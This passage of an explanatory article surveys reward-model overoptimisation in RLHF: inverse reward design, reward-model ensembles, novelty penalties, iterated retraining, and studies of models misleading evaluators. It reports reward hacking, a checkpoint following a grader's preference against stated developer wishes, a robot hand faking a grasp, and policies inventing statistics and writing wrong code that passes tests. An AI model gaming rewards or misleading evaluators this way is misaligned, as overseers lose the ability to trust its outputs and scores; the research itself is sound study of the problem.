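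The grader gap alone can't exclude this, because a model may remember only part of what it learned. In another run, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones. Even so, it said it used single quotation marks because its code had to score well with the graders, and it did not claim that anyone else wanted them.

In the number task, the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint despite increasingly emphatic statements in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it. If the cause were confusion about what the developers wanted, these statements should have corrected it.

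## Treating the reward score as evidence, and retraining the reward model

The natural remedy for treating the reward score as the goal is to treat it as evidence about the goal, but doubting a score does not by itself change what training optimises. Some researchers have therefore changed the objective to lower scores that are likely to be wrong. Others retrain the reward model as the policy changes, so that fewer of its scores are wrong.

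### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out how to treat a robot's hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. They argue that the written function should "merely be an observation about the intended reward". The designer wrote it with certain surroundings in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want there but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere.

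"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Lavaland, a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. But the designer has only maps without lava in mind, and so writes a reward function that does not penalise it. A robot that optimises this function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route to the target.

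The method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the surroundings they have in mind:

P(written reward | true objective) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Here β measures the designer's skill. At zero, the designer picks a reward function at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably they pick a good one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible objective:

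P(true objective | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true objective) × P(true objective)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the designer needs to know the true objective only implicitly. But the method needs a list of the reward functions the designer could have written and a model of how a robot would behave under each.

Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass, and the designer can write a reward that sends the robot along either. The designer's preferred route is worth 1 and the other 0. If β is 2, a designer who prefers dirt will write the dirt reward with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and one who prefers grass will write it 12% of the time. If the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, a robot that receives the dirt reward should be 88% sure that the designer prefers dirt. But the reward should not change the robot's beliefs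 about whether the designer hates lava. No route on the map crosses lava, so the designer's view of it would not have affected which reward they wrote.

The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. If it assigns a 5% chance to losing 10 points on lava, and crossing some lava would save 1 point, the expected loss from crossing is 0.5 points, so a robot that maximises its average reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of likely objectives and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

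On test maps with 5% lava, robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The same was true in a test that modelled reward hacking. In that test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one indicated a target and the other indicated grass. The researchers then replaced the terrain labels with a noisy list of 50 numbers for each terrain. The robot still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as a target.

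### What the robot has to assume

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the objectives on the list. If every objective on it ignores lava, the robot will assign no probability to lava being harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs the list to include a reasonable approximation to the true objective. Their objectives were weighted sums of features, and they point out that if a map recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would approximate the true objective well.

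The assumed errors also have to resemble the real ones. The model treats the designer's mistakes as independent, and the researchers left systematic biases to later work. This is a serious gap for reward models because raters can share a systematic bias, such as a consistent preference for confident prose. Under a method that assumed independent mistakes, that consistency would count as strong evidence that the raters wanted confident prose.

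Even when the assumptions hold, a robot that plans for the worst case can miss good outcomes. It avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers expected that robots would eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

### Scoring an answer with several reward models

Language model developers cannot write down every objective people might have for every answer. A practical substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models that fit the same comparisons but have different random starting points. Where the models disagree, the comparisons evidently did not determine the score.

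*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a constant λ times the variance of the scores. The table applies them to two invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five reward models' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
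| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.68 |

The average favours B, although one reward model has found something wrong with it. The other two rules favour A.

These rules were originally heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that they are all versions of one formula:

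cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

They derive the formula by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the low scores but incurs a penalty, weighted by β, for the KL divergence this causes. When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives the average score. As β approaches zero, its result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

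The third rule can be far off when the scores are not normally distributed. For answer B, the full formula gives 0.43 when β is 1 and −0.68 when β is 0.2. The normal version gives 0.68 and −2.2, the second of which is lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because five scores give very little information about the shape of a distribution. Even a variance estimated from five scores is typically off by about 71%.

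### Early results with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models against a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong. Using best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The lowest-score and penalty rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

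Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold reward a lot.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google ran similar experiments with human comparisons and were less optimistic. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But when two reward models fine-tuned from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

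Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members came from different starting models. On a summarisation task, answers picked by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a starting model and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. More reward hacking showed up when the judge was a language model that had not seen those comparisons.

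### Errors that all the members share

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree. Suppose each of five reward models has errors with a variance of 1, and any two models' errors correlate at 0.8. Averaging the five scores reduces the error variance only to 0.84. The variance among the five scores will be about 0.2, so a developer who used it to estimate each model's error variance would get only a fifth of the true value.

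Reward models trained on the same data are likely to make the same errors. Suppose that no answer in the data is longer than 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better. Five reward models might learn to give between 0.9 and 1.1 points per 100 words. They would then give a padded 600-word answer between 5.4 and 6.6 points, and a good 200-word answer between 1.8 and 2.2. The lowest score for the padded answer is far above the highest score for the good one, so all three rules choose the padded answer.

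Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases of this kind. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After a policy was trained against the ensemble, about 50% of its answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had only slightly preferred longer ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. All the ensemble's members gave these changes higher scores. Their scores tend to differ for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but a policy can move far beyond it, to answers where every member extrapolates in the same direction.

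### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Instead of relying on disagreement, a developer can measure how unusual an answer is. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this by training a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The second network does this poorly on unfamiliar answers, and its error becomes the penalty. The researchers trained the second network only on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tested the method on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer from 512 candidates.

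| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, including the two whose problems the second network had never seen. But picking the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward score (last column) did almost as well as the penalised score on GSM8K and better on the other two. Much of the benefit on these tests therefore came from relying less on a bad score, and a developer with a better reward model might gain less from the penalty.

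The penalty also does not correct for ordinary mistakes. If the reward model overrates a familiar kind of answer, such as one that flatters the user, the second network will still reproduce the reward model's activity accurately, so the penalty will be small.

Other recent work builds the uncertainty into a single reward model, which avoids the extra computation of running several. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) treat a score as the sum of a few factors whose strengths are uncertain. Their method separates inconsistency in people's judgements from the model's own uncertainty about which factors matter, and discourages the model from relying on many weak patterns at once. They report that it substantially reduces overoptimisation.

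All of these methods produce another number for the policy to maximise. Hahami and colleagues warn that a cautious score is only as reliable as its uncertainty estimate, which must be large where the reward model is wrong. Optimisation will favour answers whose uncertainty is underestimated.

### Retraining on the policy's current answers

Fresh comparisons can correct errors that no existing reward model detects. If the policy starts padding its answers, people can compare padded answers with concise ones, and the next reward model can learn to score padding lower. This is also a better use of people's time than collecting more comparisons that developers choose in advance, since Aouad and colleagues found that the gains from those grow extremely slowly as their number increases.

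*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes an estimate of how much retraining should help. In reinforcement learning, one round that moves the policy a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, brings a gold reward of d(α − β log d). If developers divide the same distance into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, every round brings (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

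gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. The table shows the result for the invented values α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Added by retraining | Final gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 |

With these constants, the gold reward in any one round peaks at a distance of 2.7. A single round that covers a distance of 10 goes far past the peak and leaves the policy worse than when it started, while each of the four rounds stops just before the peak.

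The α term contributes 10 in every row. Gao and colleagues associate it with the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. A new reward model has its own noise, so each round loses the same share of its apparent gain.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, although later policies may be harder to judge. It also assumes that the distances can be added across rounds, which Gao and colleagues based on how KL divergence grew during their training runs. The formula cannot hold for very large k. In the example, it would give a gold reward of 21.5 after 100 rounds, and the predicted reward has no upper limit because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at the start of each round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round, but did not know that minimum.

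### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round the policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed above its starting level. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

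What the researchers kept from earlier rounds mattered a lot. The best reward models were trained on comparisons from all rounds together. Those trained only on the latest comparisons did worse, as did those trained on a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was also worse than pooling the data, though the gap was smaller with larger reward models.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they discarded the policy after each round and trained the original one again with the new reward model. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. Its answers had become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer good alternatives to reinforce. This is a problem for applying Gao's formula, which describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. However, the formula assumes short rounds,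 and Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each, so their results do not rule out that frequent retraining could keep a continuing policy from overoptimising.

### Why this is unlike recalibrating an instrument

Retraining a reward model differs from recalibrating a thermometer against melting ice, because the reward model influences the cases it is next tested on. Training against the old reward model makes the answers it scored highly more common, including some that it scored highly only by mistake. The new comparisons therefore contain an unusually large share of the old model's mistakes.

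Answers selected for high reward scores are therefore very informative. In Gans's example, people who compared the best-of-64 winners would soon discover the overrated answer, which is rare in ordinary samples. But the new reward model will have faults too, and the next round of training will select for them. A good result on the last policy's answers shows that retraining fixed old faults, but it is weak evidence about the answers the next policy will produce.

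Wang and colleagues add that policies and their evaluators can adapt to each other and come to share blind spots. If neither the raters nor the reward model penalises a certain kind of bad answer, the new data will contain no evidence against it, and every round will produce more of it.

Retraining the reward model also makes its scores easier to misread. Reward scores have no fixed zero point, so a rise in the average from 1.5 in one round to 2.0 in the next may not mean that the policy has improved. A developer who thought of the score as an amount of helpfulness would see the rise as progress. To check, they would need people to compare the two policies' answers directly.

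### When the people who judge are wrong

In an early case from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned instead to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. Without these cues, collecting more comparisons would have made the problem worse.

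In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models, using two tasks with answers they could check. In one, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote programs to solve hard problems.

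For the reading questions, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for those. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

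They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the answers, without telling them which came from a trained policy. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The table compares their judgements of the model's answers from before and after its training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

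| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the extra approval was unearned. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because they used all the time available on the reading questions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before.

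The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less when arguing for a wrong answer. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

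The title slightly overstates the evidence if "learn to mislead" suggests an aim. Even if the policy had no such aim, training would have favoured wrong answers that people accept. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to resemble quick human checks. The models were small, there were few tasks and the time limits were short, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people misjudge today's models in ordinary use.

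Even so, the results show why retraining cannot correct every fault. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 70% of the Chatbot Arena policy's wrong answers (last column), compared with 47% before the first round. A second reward model trained on those verdicts would have rewarded convincing errors more than the old one did. The members of an ensemble fitted to the same verdicts would have scored those errors alike. Collecting several verdicts on each answer can average out raters' inconsistencies, but not a mistake that most of them make.

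A developer who distrusts the score and reads the answers instead can miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues say this can happen to people doing spot checks, including themselves. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at finding flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the policies in this study.

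The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, three to five for each question, who worked without a time limit. The evaluators' errors therefore came from their working conditions, which developers can improve with more time, expert raters or better tools for checking, just as the visual cues helped people judge the robot. This works only where somebody can eventually establish the right answer. If nobody can, a developer can't tell whether a rise in approval means better answers or only more convincing ones.
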